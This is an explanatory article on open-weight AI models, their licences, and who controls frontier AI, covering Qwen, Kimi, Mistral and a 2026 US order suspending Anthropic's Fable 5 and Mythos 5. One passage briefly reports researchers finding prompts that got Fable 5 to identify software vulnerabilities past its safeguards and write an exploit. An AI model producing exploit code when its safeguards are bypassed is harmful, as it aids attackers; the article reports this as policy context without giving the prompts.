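# Open-weight AI models from China and Europe and who controls frontier AI

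## What open-weight models are

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without its maker. A closed model stays on servers run by its owner or by hosts the owner approves, and everyone else uses it through a service. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted more than two million models on Hugging Face, the platform where most makers publish their weights.

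Few organisations can afford to train frontier models, the most capable ones that exist at a given date. Supporters of open weights argue that publishing weights keeps those few from deciding alone who may use such AI and on what terms.

The main Chinese families are Qwen (Alibaba), DeepSeek (the company of the same name), Kimi (Moonshot AI), GLM (Z.ai) and MiMo (Xiaomi). Europe has the Mistral models (Mistral AI, France) and Apertus (two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre). The best-known American models are Llama (Meta), Gemma (Google) and gpt-oss (OpenAI).

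### Weights, training and running

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the tokens into lists of numbers, combines these with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights, also called parameters, hold everything the model retained from training. Anyone can run the model with only a file of its weights and a program that does this arithmetic.

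Training sets those numbers, which start out random. A training program feeds in text, compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually followed, calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then usually train the model further on sample answers and scored attempts at tasks, so that it follows instructions. Running the model, which engineers call inference, uses the finished weights without changing them.

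A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) per parameter per token, and running it takes about two. Training takes much more computation than answering a prompt because the developer has to process trillions of tokens first. Mistral AI used 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips to train Mistral Large 3, which it published in December 2025. One server with eight such chips can run it, according to Mistral AI's model card, *Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512*. Anyone who downloads the model gets the result of the training and pays only to run it.

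### What a download allows

The owner of a closed AI service receives subscribers' text, sets the price, decides which requests the model should refuse, and can replace or withdraw the model. By contrast, when Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, anyone with enough computing power could run the model without dealing with the company, as the newsletter Interconnected noted. A firm that runs such a model itself can keep confidential documents on its own machines. However, menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4* points out that someone still has to secure the servers and limit what the model can access.

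The difference is clearest when a company retires a model. Mistral AI's documentation page *Mistral Large 3* (2025) gives 31 October 2026 as the model's deprecation date and directs new users to its successor. Customers who use Large 3 through Mistral's service will have to switch models when the company shuts it off, but those who downloaded the weights can keep running the same version for as long as they have the hardware.

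Anyone who downloads the model can also examine its internal calculations, change its weights and, if the licence allows, pass on the changed model. Some closed services sell customisation, but the model's owner keeps the resulting weights.

Most people still lack the hardware to run the largest models. Mistral's newest flagship, Large 4, needs four Nvidia B200 or B300 data-centre chips even in compressed form (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

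### How developers adapt and shrink models

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, typically on thousands of examples, whereas the original training used trillions of tokens. Developers use it to teach a model a specialist vocabulary, a neglected language or a different way of answering. They can adjust every weight, or freeze the weights and train a small add-on called an adapter, which takes less computing power. The resulting model is a derivative of the published one.

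Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. In January 2025 DeepSeek published six small models made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on text from its much larger R1. Because ordinary output text is enough, a developer can also distil a closed model, though the owner's terms of service usually forbid it. Someone who has the larger model's weights can also train the smaller model on the full list of probabilities behind each token, which carries more information than the token alone.

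Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. *Mistral Large 2.0* (Mistral AI, 2024) states that a model with 123 billion parameters needs about 297 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and about 75 at 4 bits. Quantisation loses some accuracy, and Mistral recommends the 8-bit version of Large 3 over the 4-bit one for anyone who plans to fine-tune it. Some developers now release models in low precision from the start. According to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, which works out to about four and a half bits per parameter.

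A mixture-of-experts model divides part of its network into many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them at a time. A small component called a router picks experts afresh for each token, and the division of labour it learns seldom matches subjects such as law or medicine. *Mistral 3*, from heise online, simplifies a little when it describes the experts as specialists and says that the one in the relevant field answers the question.

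Large 4 has 128 experts, of which four work at each step alongside one that is always on, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. It has about 1,050 billion parameters in total, of which 52 billion, or 5%, are active, meaning they help process a given token. A user needs enough memory for all the parameters because the router may select any expert next. The computation depends on the active parameters. By the rule of thumb above, the model needs roughly 104 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2.1 trillion if it used all its parameters.

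Quantisation and mixture of experts have both spread as models have grown. Longpre and colleagues studied Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025 and found that average model size rose 17-fold, the use of quantisation fivefold and the use of mixture of experts sevenfold.

### Open weights and open source

Programmers call software open source when anyone may read, change and pass on its source code. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard for software, published version 1.0 of its definition of open source AI in October 2024. The definition requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes.

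Nobody can exercise those freedoms fully with the weights alone, so the definition also covers what a developer would need to rework the system. The maker must publish the parameters under terms the OSI approves. It must also publish the complete code for training and running the model, including the code that filtered the data. Finally, it must supply "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This means a full description of the training data, covering their origin, selection, labelling and filtering, and a list of the data others can obtain, free or for a fee, and where to get them.

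The data requirement is a compromise, because it does not require developers to release the data themselves. All Things Open explains that European Union law lets developers train on copyrighted works but not redistribute them, and that a duty to publish everything would rule out open-source AI built on private medical records. An explanatory text from the Open Source Initiative goes a little further than the definition and includes "all legally shareable data" among the required components. Even the definition's own wording requires far more than most companies disclose, as Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla told The Decoder.

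Qwen3, which Alibaba published in 2025, is an open-weight model but not open-source AI, because it meets the licence requirement but not the data requirement. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, lists its largest versions among the flagship models under unmodified standard licences, in this case Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change, share and sell them. But Alibaba has described the training data only in broad terms and has not released the full code used to prepare it. Mistral Large 3 does not meet the data requirement either. Its entry in the European Open Source AI Index records an Apache 2.0 licence but no information about the data for either stage of training.

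Kimi K3 fails on the first freedom because some users must ask permission. Moonshot AI requires a company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Disclosing more about the data would not change that. Moonshot does not claim that the model is open source and, as Willison observes, consistently writes "open weight". Mistral has used "open source" more loosely. In October 2025, Mistral AI's *Model weights* said "We open-source" above a list that included several models closed to commercial use.

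Apertus comes closest to the OSI's standard. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 under Apache 2.0, in versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on publicly available data and documented what they used. They also published the code for data preparation and training, along with weights saved at intermediate stages. An outsider with enough computing power could try to rebuild the model, which the standard's data clause is meant to make possible.

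There are other open-source models like Apertus, mostly from research groups. OSPO Alliance (2025), a European network for open-source offices, gives OLMo, Amber and Pythia as examples of open-source AI and says Llama and Mistral's Mixtral do not qualify. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Part of that fall probably reflects a change in the kinds of models people download, since small models for classifying and comparing text dominated the earlier period.

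### What the licences permit

The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences come from ordinary software. Both let anyone use, change and sell the work without paying, provided that copies keep the licence text and copyright notice. Apache 2.0 also grants patent rights and requires people who change files to mark them as changed. Several makers of large models now write their own terms, which can't be reliably inferred from a licence's name. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) and Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) have the same title but little else in common.

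| Licence | Example | Commercial use | Selling access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3, Apertus | Open to all | Open to all |
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1 | Open to all | Open to all |
| Moonshot AI's Modified MIT | Kimi K2 | Open to all; very large products must display "Kimi K2" | Same terms |
| Kimi K3 License | Kimi K3 | Open to most; very large products must display "Kimi K3" | Separate agreement above $20 million in yearly revenue |
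| Mistral AI's Modified MIT | Devstral 2 | Closed to companies above $20 million in monthly revenue | Same terms |
| Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Mistral Large 4 | Open to most | Separate licence |
| Mistral AI Research License | Mistral Large 2 | Barred | Barred |
| Llama 4 Community License | Llama 4 | Separate licence for companies above 700 million monthly users; users must display "Built with Llama" | Same terms |

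Moonshot AI's K2 licence requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue only to display the model's name on screen. Mistral AI gives companies above its revenue threshold no rights to the model, even for testing, and applies the same restriction to derivatives made by others.

The newest licences from both firms target hosting companies. K3's terms exempt purely internal use and use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners, so the restrictions apply to rival hosts. Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Large 4's licence likewise permits commercial use and further training, but anyone who wants to offer the model as a service needs a commercial licence, news.at reports. Both companies give these models away and earn money from them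 by selling access. When Mistral AI introduced an earlier non-commercial licence for its coding model Codestral, it said that partners were building high-margin products on its work and that this sometimes did not contribute to Mistral's own success.

Mistral AI's research licence is the narrowest in the table. It allows only personal, scientific or academic work with no connection to business, and the limit covers the model's outputs as well as the model. An employee who uses the model for daily tasks breaks the terms, and so does a company that gives copies away. Meta's Llama 4 licence comes with a policy of forbidden uses, which excludes individuals living in the European Union and companies based there from licensing multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Every Llama 4 model is multimodal, so they may use products that contain Llama 4 but have no licence to build on it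 themselves.

### Why a release is final

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the maker cannot take them back. The files need no key from the maker and run on a machine with no internet connection. The maker can delete its own page, but anyone with a copy can upload it again. Kimi K3 is large but fits on a single hard drive, and a third party has already posted its own copy of the files together with the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

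In August 2024 the American company Runway removed its two-year-old image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face, but other people uploaded it again within days. Longpre and colleagues ranked the models added to the platform between August 2024 and August 2025 by downloads. Two of the re-uploaded copies accounted for 2.4% and 1.1% of downloads, together more than the 2.8% for DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded single entry.

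A user can still have a copy of a model after the licence to use it ends. Mistral AI may terminate its research licence if a user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete every copy. To enforce this, Mistral would have to find the user and then go to court in Paris. Apache 2.0 gives a developer even less control, because its copyright grant is perpetual and irrevocable.

None of this binds the maker for its next model, which is a new set of weights that the owner can release under new terms or not publish. Mistral loosened its terms and then tightened them. It released Large 2 under the research licence in July 2024, Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025, and Large 4 under the Ecosystem licence in October 2026. It also varies its terms by model. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) announced an Apache 2.0 licence in March, while The Decoder reported that the larger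 Medium 3.5 came out under a modified MIT licence with exceptions for high-revenue companies. Moonshot asked large firms for a credit with K2, and a year later it required large hosts of K3 to sign an agreement. A host that dislikes the new terms can keep serving K2 under the old ones, but without the improvements Moonshot made in between.

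## Who controls a model after its weights are published

Control over an AI model is the power to decide who can train, obtain, run, change or restrict it, and on what terms. The maker of a closed model has nearly all of that power. A company that publishes weights permanently gives up some of it and keeps the rest, so who controls Kimi K3 depends on what someone wants to do with the model.

### Six powers over a model

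Training the next model requires chips, data and skilled staff, none of which come with the published weights. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can fine-tune it, but the download doesn't give them the means to train its successor.

A developer can decide separately for each model whether to publish its weights. Moonshot AI published the weights of K3 in July 2026 and can no longer withhold them, but it can still choose whether to publish those of later models. According to Interconnected, the company kept its first Kimi model closed, found few users, and published the weights of later generations.

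Control over a model includes four powers. Running a model means using its weights to generate answers. Changing it means fine-tuning it, shrinking it or stopping it from refusing certain requests. Distributing it means passing on copies or selling access to it. Monitoring and restricting its use means reading what people type, blocking some requests and cutting off particular people or countries.

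| Power | Closed model | Open-weight model | Who can still get in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the next model | Maker | Maker | Chip sellers, and states that control chip exports |
| Publish or withhold | Maker | Maker, for future models only | The maker's government |
| Run | Maker and approved hosts | Anyone with a copy and the hardware | Chip sellers and cloud companies |
| Change | Maker; customers within limits it sets | Anyone with a copy and the hardware | The maker, through its licence |
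| Distribute | Maker | Anyone with a copy; some licences restrict paid hosting | Download platforms, and the maker through the courts |
| Watch and restrict use | Maker and approved hosts | Whoever runs the copy | A cloud company, if the user rents from one |

When a maker publishes a model's weights, the power to monitor how the model is used passes from the maker to whoever runs it. Anthropic required customers of its closed model Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study and block attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A hospital that runs Qwen on its own servers sends nothing to Alibaba, but its managers can read every prompt and decide what the model should refuse.

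### Market share and a say in decisions

A supplier can have a large market share but little control over the people who use its models. Alibaba supplies more of the open-weight models in use than anyone else, but it cannot switch off downloaded copies. Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model to only a small number of partners, and could cut off all of them. Market share still matters for future versions, because a company that has built its products around one family of models will want the next one, and only the maker can decide whether to publish it.

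Wide access to AI is also different from a say in decisions about it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the term: more people using AI, more people helping to develop it, wider sharing of the profits, and more people helping to govern it by deciding what companies build and release and under what rules. It argues that these goals sometimes conflict and that democratisation means more than easier access.

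Open weights clearly do the first. They do part of the second, since outsiders can adapt a model but rarely train one of the same size. They also spread profits, although makers have begun to claim some back through their licences. They do very little for governance. Nobody outside Moonshot voted on what K3 learned, which requests it refuses or whether to publish it. Anyone who holds a copy can overrule Moonshot on that copy, which is a real freedom, but thousands of separate decisions don't add up to a collective decision about the technology. Open weights give the public no way to keep a model off the market.

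### The argument for open weights in five premises

Written out in full, the supporters' case that published weights keep a few companies from controlling frontier AI needs five premises:

1. A few actors can grant or withdraw access to frontier AI.
2. Nobody can withdraw weights that a maker has published.
3. People who hold the weights can run and change them.
4. Open-weight models are close enough to the frontier to stand in for closed ones.
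5. Independent suppliers will keep publishing.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. If access to closed models were secure, there would be no problem to solve. If someone could recall published weights, or if holders lacked the means to run them, a download would be of little use. Testing whether open models can substitute for closed ones requires measuring the gap between them. Whether companies continue to publish weights depends on their finances and on governments, such as China's, which has proposed licences for exporting models. The premises about access, recall and use are easier to test because events in 2026 provide direct evidence about them.

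### Can a few actors withdraw access? Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, but three days later nobody could use either. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

The order came in a letter from the US Commerce Department, which Secretary Howard Lutnick signed on 12 June, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export or transfer of the two models. News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the passage that extended this to "any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement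 also covered "deemed exports", the US legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The order did not mention American users, but they lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from anyone else. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that day and had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Its other models stayed available.

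Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. It also describes how the suspension ended. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter of that date, which dropped the licence requirement for entities named in an annex. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The public had been without Fable 5 for 19 days, and the first approved organisations without Mythos 5 for two weeks.

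The evidence for who did what is good, though some of it is second-hand. Anthropic confirmed the order the same day, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later answered questions about it in Congress. The order's wording comes from journalists who obtained the letters. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out soon afterwards that the government had not published the order, its reason or its legal basis.

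Very few people took part in the decision. Kessler told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Department staff can send this kind of letter, called an "is-informed" letter, privately to one company. The legal basis is disputable. Mayer Brown notes that the same bureau had issued three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software on a cloud server is not an export. It also notes that a licence requirement covering every foreigner in the world had no precedent. Rep. Liccardo's office asked in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the statute's notice procedure. An Anthropic customer, a legal technology firm with staff in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

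A court might narrow the government's power, but users of a closed model would still depend on the company that runs it. Anthropic publicly objected to the order but cut off every customer the same evening, including those using Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

Customers lost access to the best available model, but they could go back to Anthropic's older models or switch to another company's. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". This evidence strongly supports the claim that a few actors can withdraw access, at least to American models.

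The same power works differently on open weights. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities. All of those it tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight line. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, since it made the order look pointless. If the finding is right, Lutnick could take the ability away from Fable 5 users within hours, but no letter to any company could have removed it from a machine that already held Kimi's weights.

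### Can anyone withdraw published weights?

For people who hold a copy, the answer is no, as the quick return of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Hugging Face showed.

But most people who use a large open-weight model don't have a copy of it. They send prompts to a company that does, and that company can stop serving them. Outlook Business' *China’s Moonshot Seeks Revenue-Sharing Deals with US Tech Giants* reports that analysts expect few users to run K3 on their own machines because of the cost, and describes the big cloud providers as the main route to business customers. Moonshot needs those providers too. Interconnected reports that Moonshot was so short of computing power after K3's launch that it had to stop accepting new subscribers.

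As a result, American companies now sell a Chinese model. In August 2026 Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30% of what they earned from K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which cites Reuters. Amazon was the first of the three to go ahead. It added K3 to Bedrock, its service for renting models, on 18 September, according to Báo Mới's *Amazon Bedrock của AWS chính thức tích hợp mô hình Kimi K3*. In *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, 吕 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the arrangement includes revenue sharing and that Alibaba's cloud has a similar one.

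A customer who uses K3 through Bedrock is in much the same position as a customer of a closed model. Báo Mới reports that Amazon runs K3 in the same environment as its proprietary models, with the same access controls and activity logging. Hosts can also add their own restrictions. Databricks, an American data company, forbids customers to use Kimi models or their outputs to build anything that competes with the models. Its terms call them "proprietary models", which is a fair description of the hosted service customers buy, although anyone can download the weights.

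Customers of a hosted open-weight model, unlike those of a closed one, can leave their provider and keep using the same model. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5, no other company could offer it. On the day Moonshot published K3, Willison counted seven providers selling it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If one provider drops a customer, they can move to another or run a copy on rented servers, and the model will behave the same way.

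That protection is weaker against a government than against a company, because one government can give orders to many hosts. It also depends on the licence, as Interconnected explains in the case of K3. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that American courts might not let the government ban the use of weights that a company simply downloaded, because the download could count as an exempt transfer of information. But K3's licence requires large hosts to sign a contract with Moonshot, and a contract is plainly a business dealing. The Commerce Department can block dealings with companies from rival states, and the government can put Moonshot on a sanctions list. Moonshot's demand for a share of the revenue therefore gave the government a way to restrict K3's use that a plain Apache 2.0 release would not have.

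Most people also get the model files from Hugging Face. In September 2026 Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, announced that it would buy the platform for about $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use Hugging Face and have shared at least 3 million models there, according to Nvidia figures reported by CNBC and cited in UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*.

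Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, and the US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia gain control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters story citing two unnamed people. Such questions are routine in large mergers and may lead to nothing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to everyone's models, clouds and chips and will not require Nvidia hardware, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*.

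If Nvidia broke that promise, people would keep the models they had already downloaded, but newcomers and people who share their own versions would be harmed. Storing files of this size is expensive. The maker of *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a compressed version of K3, already calls Hugging Face storage "the main bottleneck" and asks readers for donations to pay for it. There are other platforms, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, where Moonshot also has a page. An owner of Hugging Face could influence which models people find, without removing any, by raising storage prices or ranking some models lower in search results.

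### Can holders run and change the model?

The value of the right to run a model depends mainly on having enough memory. At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, holds 141 gigabytes. A standard server has eight of them, for a total of 1.13 terabytes, so K3 doesn't fit on one server.

The real requirement is somewhat higher. K3's download is 1.56 terabytes, because its number format adds a shared scaling factor to each small block of weights and some parts of the model probably use more than 4 bits. Holding it would take twelve H200s, before counting the extra memory needed for the text the model is processing. An owner would therefore need two servers, or one with newer chips. Nvidia's B300s each hold about twice as much as an H200, and Dell's copy of Moonshot AI's model card lists a Dell server with B300s as compatible.

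The smallest Qwen models are at the other end of the range. *Vibe Calibration* (2026), a paper on using language models to set up a quantum processor, describes two of them. Qwen3.5-4B is a dense model, which uses all of its 4 billion parameters for every token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture of experts. For both models and K3, the table uses 4 bits per parameter and the rule of thumb of two FLOP per active parameter per token.

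| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory for weights at 4 bits | Calculation per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 billion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB | 208 billion FLOP |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 17.5 GB | 6 billion FLOP |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 2 GB | 8 billion FLOP |

K3 needs 26 times as much computation per token as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen, but 700 times as much memory. An ordinary laptop can hold the small model, and a good consumer graphics card can hold the middle one. K3 needs data-centre equipment, which a large company, a university or a government can afford but almost no individual can. So the models that individuals can run are far smaller than the ones that compete with the best closed models.

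Outsiders can narrow that gap a little because they can change the model without Moonshot's approval or knowledge. Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit, for example, stores most weights at roughly two and a half bits each. At that rate, K3 would shrink to about 875 gigabytes and fit on a single server with eight H200s, but it would lose some accuracy.

Researchers on the quantum-processor project used the same freedom for science. They attached adapters throughout the 35-billion-parameter Qwen to teach it to calibrate a 112-qubit machine, and kept the 4-billion version for sites with little memory. They also tried Kimi K2.6 in Moonshot's coding tool without any special training. In one trial it spent many steps working out what to do, and a time limit cut it off after it started the measurement, so they dropped it from the main evaluation. One informal trial is little evidence of how good K2.6 is in general.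 But for this narrow job, a small model that the researchers could train themselves served them better than a much larger one they used without further training.

Everyone in these examples still needs chips. A holder of the weights that owns its chips depends on a supplier only when it expands or replaces them. One that rents chips depends on its provider every day, though it can copy the weights to another provider's machines. Nvidia has the largest share of the AI chip market, as NDTV notes, and has also offered K3 since August as a trial service under its own terms (NVIDIA, 2026). Other suppliers are possible. Moonshot tested K3 on other vendors' chips as well as on Nvidia's H200, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. A successful test doesn't show that those chips are as fast or as cheap to run, or that a buyer can get them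 in quantity.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run and change them if they have the right hardware. For small models, nearly everyone with a computer does. The largest models require a data-centre budget, but the organisations that have one still far outnumber the handful of companies able to train such a model.

### Does openness leave power where it was?

*Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Widder, Whittaker and West, *Nature*, 2024) is the best-known case against the whole argument. It examines what is needed to build and run AI at scale: models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power. It accepts that outsiders can inspect, reuse and build on an open model, but concludes that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in the industry, because a few large companies still control the other ingredients.

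They also argued that openness can strengthen those companies. When thousands of outside developers work with a company's free software or models, they learn its methods, fix its mistakes and build things that work with its products. Meta developed PyTorch, the framework that most AI researchers use, and benefits when new work is compatible with its own systems. Large companies also invoke openness when they lobby against regulation.

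Much of what happened in 2026 fits the analysis. Moonshot published K3 and then needed Amazon to sell it. Users who download K3 for free get it from a platform that Nvidia is trying to buy, and mostly run it on Nvidia's chips. The money from an open model goes largely to companies that were already powerful.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that open weights let more people decide what counts as acceptable behaviour for a model. This is the most important point on the other side, and it was published some months before the *Nature* article. The developer of a closed model sets the limits for everyone, whereas someone who holds a model's weights can set their own. Open weights therefore transfer power even if one seller supplies every chip in the world, because a chip seller cannot decide which questions a model on a customer's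 server will answer.

Moonshot's rise is also evidence against the claim that openness only helps incumbents. The company was founded in 2023, and Interconnected writes that practically nobody in the United States had heard of it until developers began using its open models for coding. Publishing weights attracted customers and investors that its closed model had not. But Moonshot is only a partial counterexample, because its backers include Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies.

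Widder, Whittaker and West are right about the power to train models and about who earns the money, but their conclusion is too strong if it means that a release transfers no power at all. The Fable 5 order worked because one company controlled all access to the model, even on other companies' clouds. No company has that control over K3. A release mainly takes away the ability of the powerful to stop people from using a model they already have, but it does not give those people the means to make a better one.

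### Two thought experiments

Suppose that every company, university and government in the world has a copy of one firm's last open model and the hardware to run it, and the firm then stops publishing. Nobody notices the next day. No written order can switch the model off, and everyone can keep changing it. A few actors can withdraw access to closed models, nobody can recall this open one, and its holders can run it, so the argument's premises about access, recall and use are all true.

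A year later the firm has a much better model, available only through its own service. Holders of the old model can fine-tune it, connect it to new tools and give it current information, but few of them could afford the training run needed to turn it into the new one. Anyone who needs the new abilities has to ask for access, as customers of Fable 5 did.

Permanent possession of a model's weights guarantees a minimum level of capability, but that minimum falls further behind the frontier until someone publishes a better model. How much this matters depends on the use. An archive may be able to transcribe old letters with the same model for a decade, while a bank defending its network against attackers with newer models may need a better one within a year.

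Suppose ten independent firms in ten countries each publish an excellent model every year, and all ten train on chips from a single seller. With that many suppliers, users can switch to another firm's models if one firm closes its own or goes bankrupt. But if the chip seller stops deliveries, or its government forbids them, all ten firms run short of new chips at the same time, and switching between them doesn't help users.

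The chip seller's power differs from what Lutnick and Anthropic used in June, because installed chips keep working and users would have years rather than hours to find another source. The seller also can't read anyone's prompts or change how a model behaves. It can decide who gets to train the next generation of models and how many people can afford to run them. The real market is less extreme than this hypothetical one, since Google designs its own chips with Broadcom and AMD sells others. But every firm that trains on Nvidia's chips shares that supplier with its competitors, even if it is independent in other ways.

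## Qwen and the other Chinese model families

Open weights can keep spreading access to newer AI only if someone keeps publishing newer models, and six Chinese companies now publish many of the strongest ones. Their businesses differ a lot. Alibaba runs shopping sites and a cloud service, Xiaomi makes phones and cars, and Moonshot AI has little to sell besides access to its models. Their reasons for publishing also differ, as do the reasons they might stop.

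### How Qwen became the default base model

A base model is the published model a developer starts from when fine-tuning. In 2023 the usual choices were Meta's Llama and the early Mistral models, and in 2024 Llama 3 became the leading choice. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) traces Qwen's rise to Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in September 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba published more than 100 open-weight models from that family in 2024.

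Jin and colleagues also traced fine-tuned models on a Hugging Face leaderboard back to the official models they were built from. Developers had made 287 from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and only 33 from Alibaba's similar-sized Qwen2, both released in the first half of 2024. Qwen led among the 3-billion-parameter models that the two companies released that September, with 207 fine-tuned models built from Qwen2.5 and 55 from Llama 3.2. The comparison is rough because it covers one leaderboard and two pairs of small models, but the timing fits Lambert and Brand's account.

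Much of Qwen's appeal was its range of sizes. Developers choose a base model partly by available memory, and Alibaba had a model for nearly every machine. The Qwen3 family of April 2025 grew to 66 models. Qwen3.5, which followed in February 2026, ranged from 0.8 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, to 397 billion. DonanımHaber's *Büyük AI duyurusundan sonra Alibaba Qwen’in lideri istifa etti* lists four sizes below 10 billion. Developers can try an idea on a small Qwen model and move to a larger one with mostly the same software. The small models account for most of the family's downloads.

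Permissive licences also helped. Alibaba released most of Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0, and a copy of the Qwen3.6 documentation on OproAI lists the same licence for all the open-weight models. But permissive licences don't explain everything. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which has 207 descendants, was one of the exceptions to Apache 2.0, and its ban on commercial use evidently didn't deter hobbyists and researchers.

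Alibaba also kept releasing new versions while Meta, its main rival, slowed down. Meta released Llama 4 in the same month as Qwen3 and then released little for a year. Google and Mistral kept releasing models, but Lambert and Brand found that adoption of their models stagnated, so frequent releases weren't enough without good models in a range of sizes.

### Which flagships Alibaba published

Alibaba calls its top tier of models Max, and it has nearly always kept that tier closed.

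| Flagship | Date | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | February 2026 | Published under Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | By July 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Published without some features, under Qwen's own licence |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed |

The largest model that Alibaba released openly with Qwen3.5 had 397 billion parameters and did not have "Max" in its name. Intellibrain's *Alibaba's Qwen 3.5* (2026) confirms the model's licence.

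With Qwen4-Max, Alibaba returned to its usual practice of keeping the weights of its Max models closed, after one exception. That exception was the 3.8 flagship, which the Qwen team described in its model card as the first Max-class model to get an open release. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, wrote that Qwen4-Max stays closed "unlike earlier Qwen flagships", but the model card is the better source on this point.

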